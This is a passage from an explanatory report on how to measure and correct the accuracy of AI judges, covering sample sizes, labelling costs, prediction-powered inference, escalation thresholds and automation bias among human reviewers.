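Suppose a judge makes 10 errors on 100 cases, and its developers add a line to its instructions for each error. The judge may then get all 100 right, but that score cannot show whether the new lines help with other similar cases or fit only those ten. The intervals above do not apply to that score, because they are valid only if the cases had no influence on the judge.

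Choosing among several versions has the same effect, even if nobody reads the individual errors. In an invented example, a team tries ten sets of instructions on the same 100 cases, and each version has a true accuracy of exactly 95 percent. If their errors were independent, there would be a 31 percent chance that at least one version made 0 or 1 errors and so appeared to beat the target. Real versions share many errors, so the effect is smaller but still present.

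*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives a real example of how unreliably a small sample identifies the best prompt. A small model sorted 120 customer-support tickets under eight prompts. In 43 percent of random draws of 20 tickets, the prompt that scored highest on the draw was not the best on all 120. The paper also counts it as contamination to adjust the prompt after looking over a few disagreements, even informally.

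The remedy is to set the test cases aside at random before anyone looks at them. The team must then label more cases than the sample-size formula gives. The split recommended by hamel.dev leaves about 40 to 45 percent of the labelled cases for the final test, so a test on 630 cases would require 1,400 to 1,575 labelled cases in total. A team could keep the same number of test cases and reduce the total by tuning on fewer. If the judge fails the final test and the developers revise it in response, those test cases become tuning cases, and the next test needs new ones.

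### More cases, or more labellers per case

A budget of 1,890 labels can cover 1,890 cases with one label each or 630 cases with three labels each. If every label is correct, the second and third labels on a case add no information. At a measured accuracy of 97 percent, the interval is roughly plus or minus 0.8 percentage points with 1,890 cases and 1.3 with 630. The choice is harder when labellers disagree.

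Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree* (2025). They built a simulator that compares two AI models with human labels. For each simulated case, it draws the probability of people choosing each label from a distribution fitted to real data. It then uses those probabilities to draw labels for the people and for model A. Model B's answers come from the same probabilities mixed with random noise, so A is better than B by design. They tested whether a given number of cases and labels was enough to show A's advantage with statistical significance.

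The data came from five sets of labels: comments rated for toxicity, chatbot conversations rated for safety, texts rated for offensiveness by people in 21 countries, and two questions about job-related tweets. The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and from 1 to 500 labels per case. The table gives the smallest budget that was enough to identify the better model when noise made up 30 percent of B's mixture, and the number of labels per case that worked best at that budget. Accuracy means matching the most common human label. Total variation compares the spread of human answers with that of the model's answers.

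| Dataset | Budget, accuracy | Labels per case | Budget, total variation | Labels per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 possible answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 possible answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a post about the work, says that the usual 1, 3 or 5 labellers per case are often too few and that reliable results often need more than 10. This advice applies to measuring the range of human opinion. For measuring accuracy against a majority label, the post recommends more cases, and 1 or 2 labels per case worked best in four of the five datasets.

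The very high numbers of labels per case are also partly a result of how the simulator works. A budget of 1,000 labels, with 120 on each comment, covers only 8 comments. That can be enough in the simulation because model B receives the same share of noise on every case. A real judge may be flawless on most cases but fail on one kind, and 8 comments would probably not include that kind. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other kinds of noise and lacked the resources to check their results on newly collected labels.

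Their simulator also treats every label as independent, although one person usually labels many cases. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real labels to allow for this. In the toxicity data, the same people had labelled comments in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the budget needed for accuracy from 500 labels to 2,500. One label per comment was still best for the toxicity data, but accuracy now worked best with 40 labels per case on the safety data and 100 on the offensiveness data. So it isn't settled that accuracy always favours more cases over more labels per case.

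When the target is accuracy on questions with one right answer, it is better to spread the labelling budget over many cases and get second labels for a random sample of them to estimate how often the labels are wrong. Many labels per case make sense when the target is about how people's opinions are divided.

### Verdicts that change on a rerun

A judge can give two different verdicts on the same case because language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and many developers assume that a temperature of 0 makes the verdicts repeatable. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested this on the open-source safety-evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software did not set a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on borderline cases flipped between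 pass and fail, in the worst cases about half the time.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips but did not end them. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, the verdicts on 1 or 2 of 7 borderline cases kept changing even when Tamba forced the model to pick its most likely next word every time. Because these cases were borderline, they do not show how often verdicts change overall. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites studies in which the same verdict came back more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 percent at temperature 1. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer a temperature setting.

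Running a judge twice on the same cases gives an upper limit on its accuracy without any human labels. If a case has one right answer and the two verdicts conflict, at least one of them is wrong. A judge whose verdicts differ between runs on 5 percent of cases can therefore be at most 97.5 percent accurate on average over the two runs, and to reach a 99 percent target, its verdicts can differ on no more than 2 percent. Bosse and colleagues report that their two Gemini agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 of the 1,499 questions, or 4.7 percent, so their average accuracy was at most 97.7 percent. The full system, which combined several agents, could be more accurate.

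Consistent verdicts don't guarantee a minimum accuracy, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. Reruns also don't enlarge the sample. Running 100 cases 20 times produces 2,000 verdicts, but they still cover only 100 cases. Reruns help average out verdicts that change between runs, but the confidence interval should still use n = 100.

### When a result expires

An accuracy figure applies to one version of a judge, including its model, instructions and settings. A change of model, like the one that disrupted MagicSchool's factual accuracy judge, can happen without notice. tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026) warns that a name such as "latest" can start to point to a different model without the user changing any code, and recommends calling a fixed version. When a new version replaces that one, the team can test it on the old labelled set without labelling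 more cases, provided that nobody has used the set for tuning and it still resembles current cases.

New kinds of case can make a result obsolete even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge is 97 percent accurate on familiar cases and 85 percent on a new kind. Once the new kind makes up a sixth of all cases, overall accuracy falls to 95 percent. The FutureSearch questions were written in autumn, and 84 of them concerned Atlantic hurricanes and extreme weather. A set written in spring would have a different mix, and the measured accuracy might not hold for it.

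Regular fresh samples can reveal such changes, but small samples may take months to do so. If a team labels 100 new cases each month and raises an alarm at 10 or more errors, a drop in the judge's accuracy from 97 to 90 percent would trigger the alarm in only 55 percent of months.

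## The cost of labels and how AI verdicts can stretch them

It takes about 630 labelled cases to show that a judge with 97 percent accuracy beats a 95 percent target. The expert in the FutureSearch study averaged 13 minutes per case, and at that rate the labelling would take about 136 hours, or more than three weeks of full-time work. A verdict from an AI judge costs a few cents or less. A team still needs people to label some cases to find out how often the verdicts are wrong, but it can combine a few labels with many verdicts.

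### What a label costs

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) report in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* that having doctors rate answers to medical questions in Rwanda cost about $9.17 per answer. Community health workers had submitted the questions, and local clinicians and five AI models had answered them. Six doctors rated the answers to 524 questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Most questions had six answers, so the doctors rated about 3,000. The total would be about $27,500 if the fee covered both doctors who scored each answer, or about $55,000 if each doctor received it.

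Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive of the five AI judges, cost about 12 cents per answer, 75 times less than the doctors. It was the best judge, but it matched the doctors on only 4 of the 11 criteria. A match means at least a 95 percent probability that the judge's average score was within 0.2 points of the doctors' average. The other judges matched on 3 criteria or fewer, and the best weighted combination of judges matched on 5. The judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score on demographic bias, although the doctors had found problems in some.

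The AI judge and the doctors had similar averages but agreed little on individual answers, with an average kappa of 0.22 between the judge and a doctor. Agreement among the doctors was only slightly higher, at 0.32, so some of the mismatch probably comes from the difficulty of the task.

Checking every answer after a chatbot launches would cost far more than a one-off study. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, human checks would cost over $13 million a year even at a tenth of the doctors' fee, according to *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. At 12 cents per answer, an AI judge would still cost about $1.7 million a year.

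In RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of an AI judge with that of non-experts. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 school essays, which took five hours and cost $300 per person at $60 an hour. GPT-4.1 graded the same number of essays in 10 seconds for 19 cents. Three research assistants with little training in biology each took four hours to grade 48 biology answers, at a cost of $240 per person, while GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost 16 cents. Even at crowd-work rates of about $16 an hour including fees, a person would have cost roughly 400 times as much as GPT-4.1 on both tasks.

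Dev and colleagues measured accuracy as the average distance from experts' scores. GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the experts' than the assistants' were, by 3 percent of the scale on essays and 1.5 percent on biology. The biology difference could be due to chance, and the researchers calculated that their samples were too small to reliably detect differences of either size. The savings also depend on experts having already scored the cases. A team that wants to test its own judge usually has to pay for those expert labels.

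The table prices some of the sample sizes calculated earlier, using the RAND hourly rate and the Rwandan fee for illustration:

| Target | Judge's true accuracy | Cases | Hours at 13 minutes each | Cost at $60 an hour | Cost at $9.17 a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96% | 2,740 | 594 | $35,620 | $25,130 |
| 95% | 97% | 630 | 136 | $8,190 | $5,780 |
| 95% | 98% | 250 | 54 | $3,250 | $2,290 |
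| 99% | 99.5% | 1,990 | 431 | $25,870 | $18,250 |

These prices cover one label per case. Writing the rubric, adjudication, second labels and cases for tuning the judge all cost extra.

### How a judge's errors distort a pass rate

Many teams use a judge to find out how good another system is, for example what share of a chatbot's replies deserve to pass. If "positive" means a pass, the share of replies that the judge passes is:

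observed rate = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c)

Here θ is the true pass rate, s is the judge's true positive rate and c is its true negative rate. The first term counts good replies that the judge passes, and the second counts bad replies that it passes by mistake. Solving for θ gives:

θ = (observed rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Suppose a judge with s = 0.95 and c = 0.97 passes 80 percent of replies. The true rate of good replies is then (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.77 / 0.92, or 83.7 percent. As a check, if 837 of 1,000 replies are good, the judge passes about 795 of them and about 5 of the 163 bad ones, for a total of 800, or 80 percent.

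The size and direction of the distortion depend on the true rate. The table compares this judge with a weaker one that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use as an example:

| True pass rate | Observed rate, s = 0.95, c = 0.97 | Observed rate, s = 0.90, c = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.4% | 42.0% |
| 50% | 49.0% | 60.0% |
| 75% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
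| 95% | 90.4% | 87.0% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 90.0% |

The weaker judge makes bad chatbots look much better than they are and good ones look worse. A chatbot with no bad replies would score only 90 percent. At a true rate of 75 percent, the judge's two kinds of error cancel out, so the observed rate is correct even though 15 percent of the verdicts are wrong.

If the judge has the same s and c for every chatbot, its errors narrow the gaps between the chatbots' scores but keep their order. In practice, s and c can differ between chatbots. A judge that is right on 95 percent of cases can overstate one chatbot's score by 5 points and understate another's by 5, so it could rank two chatbots in the wrong order if their true scores are less than 10 points apart.

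In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) used Llama 3 70B's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for ten leading models. Llama was right on 79 percent of the questions, but the resulting ranking was very different from the true one. A model lost a point whenever it was right and Llama was wrong. On yes-or-no questions, if every model is right wherever the judge is right, the ranking reverses completely, because the best model disagrees with the judge most often.

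### Uncertainty about the judge's error rates

The correction needs values for s and c, which a team has to estimate from labelled cases. Treating these estimates as exact makes the result look much more precise than it is. Lee and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, calculate an interval that includes this extra uncertainty. With o for the observed rate, n for the number of verdicts, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of labelled good and bad replies, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

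[o(1 − o)/n + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)²

In an invented example, the judge with s = 0.95 and c = 0.97 reads 10,000 replies and passes 80 percent. The team estimated s and c from 100 good replies and 100 bad ones. If it treats those estimates as exact, the corrected rate is 83.7 percent, plus or minus 0.9 points. The full formula includes the uncertainty in s and c, which widens the margin to 4.0 points. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the interval runs from 80.2 to 89.0 percent. Even unlimited verdicts would barely narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating s from only 100 good replies.

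The team could therefore get a more precise estimate from the same 200 labels by including more good replies. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 labelled cases of each kind, then using the judge's estimated error rates and the observed pass rate to decide how to split the rest. In this example the best split is about 174 good replies and 26 bad ones, which reduces the uncertainty to plus or minus 3.3 points. A random sample of 200 replies would contain about 167 good ones and do almost as well. A half-and-half set, like the one skills.sh recommends, suits a test of the judge's two error rates but is inefficient for estimating a high pass rate.

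Labelling 200 random replies and ignoring the judge would give plus or minus 5.1 points, so this judge helps. The weaker judge in the table would make the estimate less precise, since correcting its verdicts with the same 200 random labels gives plus or minus 7.7 points. Real judges may often have the same problem. Lee and colleagues tested several on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people compare chatbots' replies. They report on their conference poster that none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, though stronger judges came closer.

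### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct the judge's average is to measure how far it is off on a labelled sample and add the difference. This method is called prediction-powered inference. With a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0:

estimate = average verdict on all cases + average of (label − verdict) on the labelled cases

Suppose the judge passes 80 percent of 10,000 replies. On a random 200 of them, the labellers pass 168 and the judge passes 161. The difference is 7 in 200, or 3.5 points. Adding this to the judge's 80 percent gives an estimate that the labellers would pass 83.5 percent of all 10,000 replies.

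With labels alone, the uncertainty depends on how much the labels vary. With this method, it depends mostly on how often the labels and verdicts differ, so it is much smaller if the judge is good. In an invented example, the true pass rate is 80 percent and a judge gets 5 percent of verdicts wrong, with equal numbers of wrong passes and wrong fails. The labels have a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, while the differences between labels and verdicts have a variance of 0.05. With a very large number of verdicts, the team therefore needs 0.05 / 0.16, or about 31 percent, of the labels it would need without the judge.

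At a true rate of 95 percent, the variance of the labels falls to 0.0475, so the same judge does not reduce the number of labels needed. Dorner and colleagues describe a tuned version that avoids doing worse than the labels alone. It takes a weighted average of the plain estimate and the labels-only estimate, and gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative.

| True pass rate | Labels needed, plain version | Labels needed, tuned version |
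|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 19% |
| 80% | 31% | 29% |
| 90% | 56% | 48% |
| 95% | 105% | 78% |
| 97% | 172% | 98% |

The judge is 95 percent accurate in every row, but it becomes less useful as the chatbot improves because its errors start to outnumber the bad replies it is supposed to count.

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled cases to resemble the rest. Suppose the team in the 83.7 percent example had labelled equal numbers of good and bad replies. The labellers would pass 50 percent of them and the judge 49 percent, so the method would add 1 point to the judge's overall pass rate of 80 percent and estimate 81 percent. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 83.7 percent, since it only requires s and c to be the same for labelled and unlabelled replies.

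That condition can also fail. In the Rwandan study, the odds that Gemini 2.5 Pro would give a higher score more than tripled with each standard step up in answer length, so its error rates on short answers would probably not hold for long ones. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating s and c separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group, and averaging the results.

Both methods also treat the human labels as correct, so any bias in the labels carries over to the estimate. The Rwandan doctors tended to score other clinicians' answers higher than AI answers, and this preference was stronger than any AI judge's preference for its own model family. Their preference could be a bias, or the clinicians' answers may have suited local practice better.

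### Why the saving is often limited to half

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction method, meaning one whose estimates are right on average, can save more than half the labels. The proof assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the labels are correct, and that the team picks the labelled cases at random. It also assumes that the judge is right at least half the time and that the method uses only the labels and verdicts.

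Even with unlimited AI verdicts, any unbiased method that combines them with human labels needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many labels as it would take to reach the same precision with labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between labels and verdicts. This follows from the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference reaches this limit, so no other unbiased method can need fewer labels.

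The other part gives the highest possible ρ². Suppose the model and the judge are both 95 percent accurate. Of 100 answers, 5 are wrong, and the judge gives 5 wrong verdicts. The verdicts are most informative if the judge fails all 5 wrong answers and its 5 errors are all good answers that it also fails. It then fails 10 answers, half of them correctly, and ρ² is (2 × 0.95 − 1) / (2 × 0.95), or 0.47. The team still needs 53 percent of the labels. As both accuracies approach 100 percent, ρ² approaches one half, and no other combination that meets the conditions exceeds that limit.

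Savings can be larger when the judge makes fewer errors than the model it grades. If it makes half as many, it can multiply the effective number of labels by up to four instead of two. This is why the judge in the table could save 71 percent of the labels at a true pass rate of 80 percent, where it made a quarter as many errors as the chatbot.

In the researchers' tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, AI verdicts usually saved fewer human labels than the theoretical limit. Pass/fail verdicts in these tests saved more than half the labels only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When Llama 3.1 405B gave a probability that each multiple-choice answer was right, the saving also slightly exceeded half for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5 percent less accurate than the judge. Earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues cite rarely got the equivalent of more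 than 50 percent extra labels, which reduces the human labels needed by a third. These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier. Newer judges are more accurate, but so are the models they grade, and the theorem depends on how accurate the judge is compared with the model it grades.

The theorem matters less when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, comparing a claim with its source may be easier for a model than writing a well-sourced answer. Dividing the cases by subject could also help, because a judge may be better than the model it is judging on some subjects. But when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4 on 57 subjects, it could have saved more than half the labels on only 6 of them.

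The same limit applies when a team uses a second judge to reduce the number of labels needed to test the first. If both give pass or fail verdicts and the second is no more accurate than the first, a test that needs 630 labels without the second judge would still need at least about 315 with it. For example, if both judges are 97 percent accurate and their errors are independent, the test needs about 335 labels. If half of each judge's errors are on the same cases, it needs about 480.

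Saving half the labels is still worthwhile. At 13 minutes per case, it would cut labelling time from 136 hours to 68. But it would disappoint a team that planned to replace nearly all of its labellers.

### Planning the number of labels

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives a formula for working out in advance how many human labels to combine with AI verdicts. The AI judge rates every case, and people rate a random subset. The method predicts the missing human ratings from the verdicts and uses the subset to correct the predictions. Like prediction-powered inference, it estimates the average rating that people would have given. The estimate remains valid even if the predictions are poor, because the team knows each case's chance of being selected for human review.

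Let n* be the number of human ratings the study would need without a judge, N the number of verdicts, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the verdicts predict. The required number of human ratings, n, satisfies:

N/n* = 1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − R²)

If n* is 200 and R² is 0.70, 2,000 verdicts reduce the number of human ratings needed to 65. However many verdicts the team adds, it will need at least n*(1 − R²) ratings, which is 60 here. When R² is low, extra verdicts are almost useless. If n* is 100 and R² is 0.1, doubling the verdicts from 200 to 400 lowers the requirement only from 95 ratings to 92.

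The team has to estimate R² from earlier data or a pilot study, and an estimate that is too high makes the main study too small. If the team assumes 0.70 and collects 65 ratings, but the real value is 0.50, the result is only as precise as about 126 ratings would be without a judge.

The team can also label more of the cases where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. In one example with two groups of 500 cases, the judge's R² is 0.8 in one group and 0.3 in the other. The most efficient design takes 33 human ratings from the first group and 61 from the second, for a total of 94, while sampling both at the same rate would take about 101. Larger differences between groups save more, up to 12.9 percent of the ratings in the paper's examples, but values of 0.6 and 0.3 saved barely 2 percent. Choosing cases this way helps much less than using a better judge. The final estimate must again weight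 each group by its real size.

### Estimating the graders' effects

UK AISI proposes a statistical model that estimates evaluation results and grader behaviour together. The model adds up the effects of factors on a score, such as which AI system wrote the answer and whether a person or an AI judge graded it. It can handle pass/fail verdicts, ratings on a scale and counts of mistakes. It gives a range of plausible values for each effect, so a team can see how good a system is and how strict each grader is.

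Williams and colleagues used a statistical model of this kind and found that GPT-5's odds of giving a higher score were a third of the doctors' odds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's were almost six times the doctors'. Such a model can show that an AI judge is harsher or more lenient than people, but not which of them is right. People and the judge also need to grade some of the same answers, or comparable ones, because otherwise low scores could reflect either a strict judge or poor answers. If a judge is lenient only towards answers from its own model family, the statistical model needs a separate effect for that combination of judge and family.

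### What a corrected average leaves unchanged

These methods improve estimates about a whole set of cases, but they don't correct individual verdicts. In the example with 1,000 replies, the team can correct the pass rate from 80 to 83.7 percent. The judge has still failed about 42 good replies and passed about 5 bad ones, and the correction doesn't show which replies those are.

The corrected figure is enough to compare two chatbots or to report how often one fails, but it doesn't help a user who receives one of the 5 bad replies. Finding those replies requires choosing which individual cases to send to human reviewers.

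## Which verdicts people should review, and how well they review them

A team that needs individual verdicts to be right can have people decide every case with the AI verdict as advice, decide only the cases the AI judge escalates, or audit a random sample of verdicts afterwards. Many teams will need to combine these roles, because each leaves different errors uncorrected.

### What each role can guarantee

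If people decide every case, they have a chance to catch any error. This suits work such as medical diagnosis, where someone has to answer for each decision. But it guarantees only that a person made the final decision, and that person may simply have accepted the AI's verdict. It also saves little labour, because people still read everything.

Escalation saves most of that labour by letting the judge settle the cases it seems sure of and sending people only the rest. Under certain conditions, a team can guarantee how often the settled verdicts match human labels. However, people cannot correct mistakes in cases they don't see. The judge also has to escalate sparingly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises research on how people work with automation, notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid. Similarly, false flags took up most of the attention of MagicSchool's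 analysts.

A random audit can estimate the error rate of all the verdicts because each has the same chance of selection, however confident the judge was. For the estimate to be reliable, the auditors should decide each case before they see the verdict. The audit corrects only the errors in the sample, often too late to prevent harm. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), researchers drew a random 20 percent of their AI judges' results and checked these 272 items by hand against the recorded verdicts. They confirmed 96 percent, but some of that agreement may come from seeing the verdicts.

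### Escalation with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose which AI verdicts to keep so that they reach a set level of agreement with people. The AI judges compare two texts, such as two summaries, and predict which one people prefer. The method requires a confidence score for each verdict, and the judge does not decide when that score is below a threshold.

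The most obvious confidence score, the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, is usually too high. On AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies, GPT-4's probabilities differed from its real rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points. Asking the model to state its confidence worked no better. Jung and colleagues instead simulate a group of labellers. They prompt the model five times, each time with five example decisions by a different person, and average the resulting probabilities, so confidence falls when the simulated labellers disagree. This method reduced the average gap to 9.5 points.

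Imitating real people may explain only a small part of that gain. When the researchers gave the examples random labels, the gap was 11.3 points, so most of the improvement on AlpacaEval seems to come from averaging over several prompts.

Setting the threshold requires human-labelled cases, and the main experiments used 500. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and uses only the labelled cases above it. From the number of mismatches among them, it calculates an upper limit for the true mismatch rate. If this limit is within the target, the procedure lowers the threshold slightly and repeats the calculation. It stops when the limit first exceeds the target, and keeps the last threshold that passed.

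Suppose the target is 95 percent agreement, and 145 labelled cases lie above the threshold. Seven mismatches would give a measured mismatch rate just under 5 percent, but to be 90 percent confident that the true rate is below 5 percent, the team can accept no more than 3. Even with no mismatches, the same confidence requires at least 45 labelled cases above the threshold for a 95 percent target and 230 for a 99 percent target.

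The guarantee is:

P(verdict matches the human label, given confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the mismatch rate the team accepts. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. Jung and colleagues set δ to 0.1, so up to one labelled set in ten may produce a threshold that is too lenient.

The guarantee is an average over the cases the judge decides, so it doesn't apply to any single verdict or to the escalated cases. It also concerns agreement with human labels, not accuracy. It assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. When the researchers set the threshold on conversations with some chatbots and tested it on conversations with different ones, the method still met its target in more than 90 percent of runs. A new subject or a revised rubric could be a much bigger change than a switch of chatbots.

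To save money, the researchers arranged three judges in a row. Mistral 7B, a small and cheap model, decides first. If its confidence is too low, the case goes to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. If GPT-4 is not confident enough either, the system gives no verdict, and a team could send the case to a person. The version of *Trust or Escalate* submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, gives these results for comparisons of summaries, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data:

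| Target agreement | Agreement achieved | Cases the judges decided | Cases left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.2% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| 80% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 55.7% | 44.3% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 28.9% | 71.1% |

GPT-4 alone agreed with people on fewer than 80 percent of these comparisons, so the method reaches levels of agreement that GPT-4 could not reach if it judged every case. At the 90 percent target, the method succeeded in 90.8 percent of the splits, consistent with the guarantee set by δ. A simpler rule, which accepts any GPT-4 verdict with a confidence of at least 90 percent, succeeded in only 42 percent of the splits.

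At a 95 percent target, people would have to decide 71 of every 100 comparisons. The tests did not go as high as 99 percent. Newer AI judges could probably decide more cases, and so could AI judges working on questions of fact, where personal taste matters less.

The escalated cases also tend to be harder for people. In a test on chatbot conversations, Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels per case. On average, 90.2 percent of labellers agreed with the majority on cases the AI judges had decided, and 81.5 percent on cases they had not. A team that escalates its doubtful cases should therefore expect its reviewers to make more mistakes on them than on a random sample.

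### The confident errors that remain

In an invented example, an AI judge gives 1,000 verdicts, and 50 are wrong. It escalates 87 cases (8.7 percent) to people, roughly the share on which FutureSearch's three Gemini agents disagreed. The escalated cases contain 30 of the 50 errors, and people fix 95 percent of those 30.

| | Escalated | Not escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 87 | 913 | 1,000 |
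| Errors before review | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Errors after review | 1.5 | 20 | 21.5 |

Accuracy rises from 95 to about 97.9 percent, although people read fewer than one case in eleven. If the reviewers also wrongly overturn 5 percent of the 57 correct verdicts among the escalated cases, accuracy rises only to about 97.6 percent.

The judge was confident about nearly all the remaining errors. Even perfect reviewers could not raise accuracy above 98 percent, because they never see the 20 errors the judge does not escalate. To reach 99 percent, the judge would have to escalate at least 40 of its 50 errors.

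A random audit can find some of the errors among the judge's confident verdicts. If auditors read 100 of the 913 cases that the judge settled, they should find about 2 errors, with roughly a 10 percent chance of finding none. Correcting 2 errors barely changes the accuracy, but the audit also estimates how often the confident verdicts are wrong and may reveal a common cause. If both errors involve a missing deadline, for example, the team can fix the rubric and rerun the judge on every case.

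Some teams escalate verdicts to a person when several judges disagree, instead of relying on one judge's confidence. Clegg, Hawkins and Habli (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, recommend human review of safety-critical verdicts when agreement between evaluators is low. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system for historical documents in which people settle conflicts between independent models. The reviewer sees two competing answers, so there is no single suggestion to approve without checking.

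However, disagreement between models is a poor way to find confident errors, because different models often make the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 84 confident errors by one judge with the verdicts of three language models on the same cases. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, while independent errors would have produced about 121 repeats. Some of these "errors" may be bad human labels, but the doctors had been unanimous in nearly all of the sampled health cases. A team that sent only disputed cases to people would have missed most of these errors.

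### What seeing the verdict does to a reviewer

A person who reads the AI's verdict before giving their own no longer gives an independent opinion. Researchers call over-reliance on a machine's output "automation bias" and the pull of the first answer a person sees "anchoring". *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect on labels in an experiment with 410 online workers.

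The main task was to mark which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided. Three others saw GPT-4's suggestions, one as plain text, one as text marked as coming from AI, and one as answers already highlighted.

The suggestions did not save time. People took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with suggestions and 54 seconds without, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness, which may explain the difference. People with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and mostly accepted what GPT-4 proposed. The majority chose 81 to 87 percent of the labels on GPT-4's list when they saw the suggestions, depending on how the suggestions appeared, compared with 40 percent when they did not see them.

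This shift made GPT-4 look much better. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text, although its answers were the same in both comparisons. The labellers also seemed more reliable. All five accepted 38 percent of the highlighted suggestions, compared with 8 percent when they worked unaided. High agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence of quality if they have all seen the same AI answer.

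People with suggestions did about as well as the others on questions that tested whether they understood the task, so carelessness does not seem to explain the result. The experiment also doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse, because the themes are open to interpretation and GPT-4 may have pointed out some that people had overlooked. The number of excerpts labeled as being about basing decisions on data, for instance, rose from 4 to 19. But a score based on the assisted labels does not measure how well GPT-4 matches people who decide for themselves.

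Reviewers also miss errors when there is a clear right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. Reviewers caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors they could find only by applying the definitions printed on the screen. One suggestion was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21 percent of reviewers accepted it.

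A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers had no clear effect. Neither did starting the task with three wrong suggestions, which might have made people more wary. Reviewers who had expressed more negative attitudes towards AI were more accurate, but this is a correlation, and choosing sceptics as reviewers may not produce the same gain. People in one condition had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They made fewer corrections, which Beck and colleagues present as a sign of mental shortcuts, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was no lower.

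Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better without them. More than half of the suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, and reviewers may be less watchful when errors are rare.

Review can easily make a good judge worse. Suppose a judge makes 50 errors in 1,000 verdicts and reviewers catch 82 percent of them, which fixes 41. If the reviewers also overturn more than 41 of the 950 correct verdicts, or 4.3 percent, accuracy falls. If they catch only 31 percent of the errors, accuracy falls when they overturn more than 1.6 percent of the correct verdicts.

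### When review helps

Expertise reduces over-reliance on AI but does not remove it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rates were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

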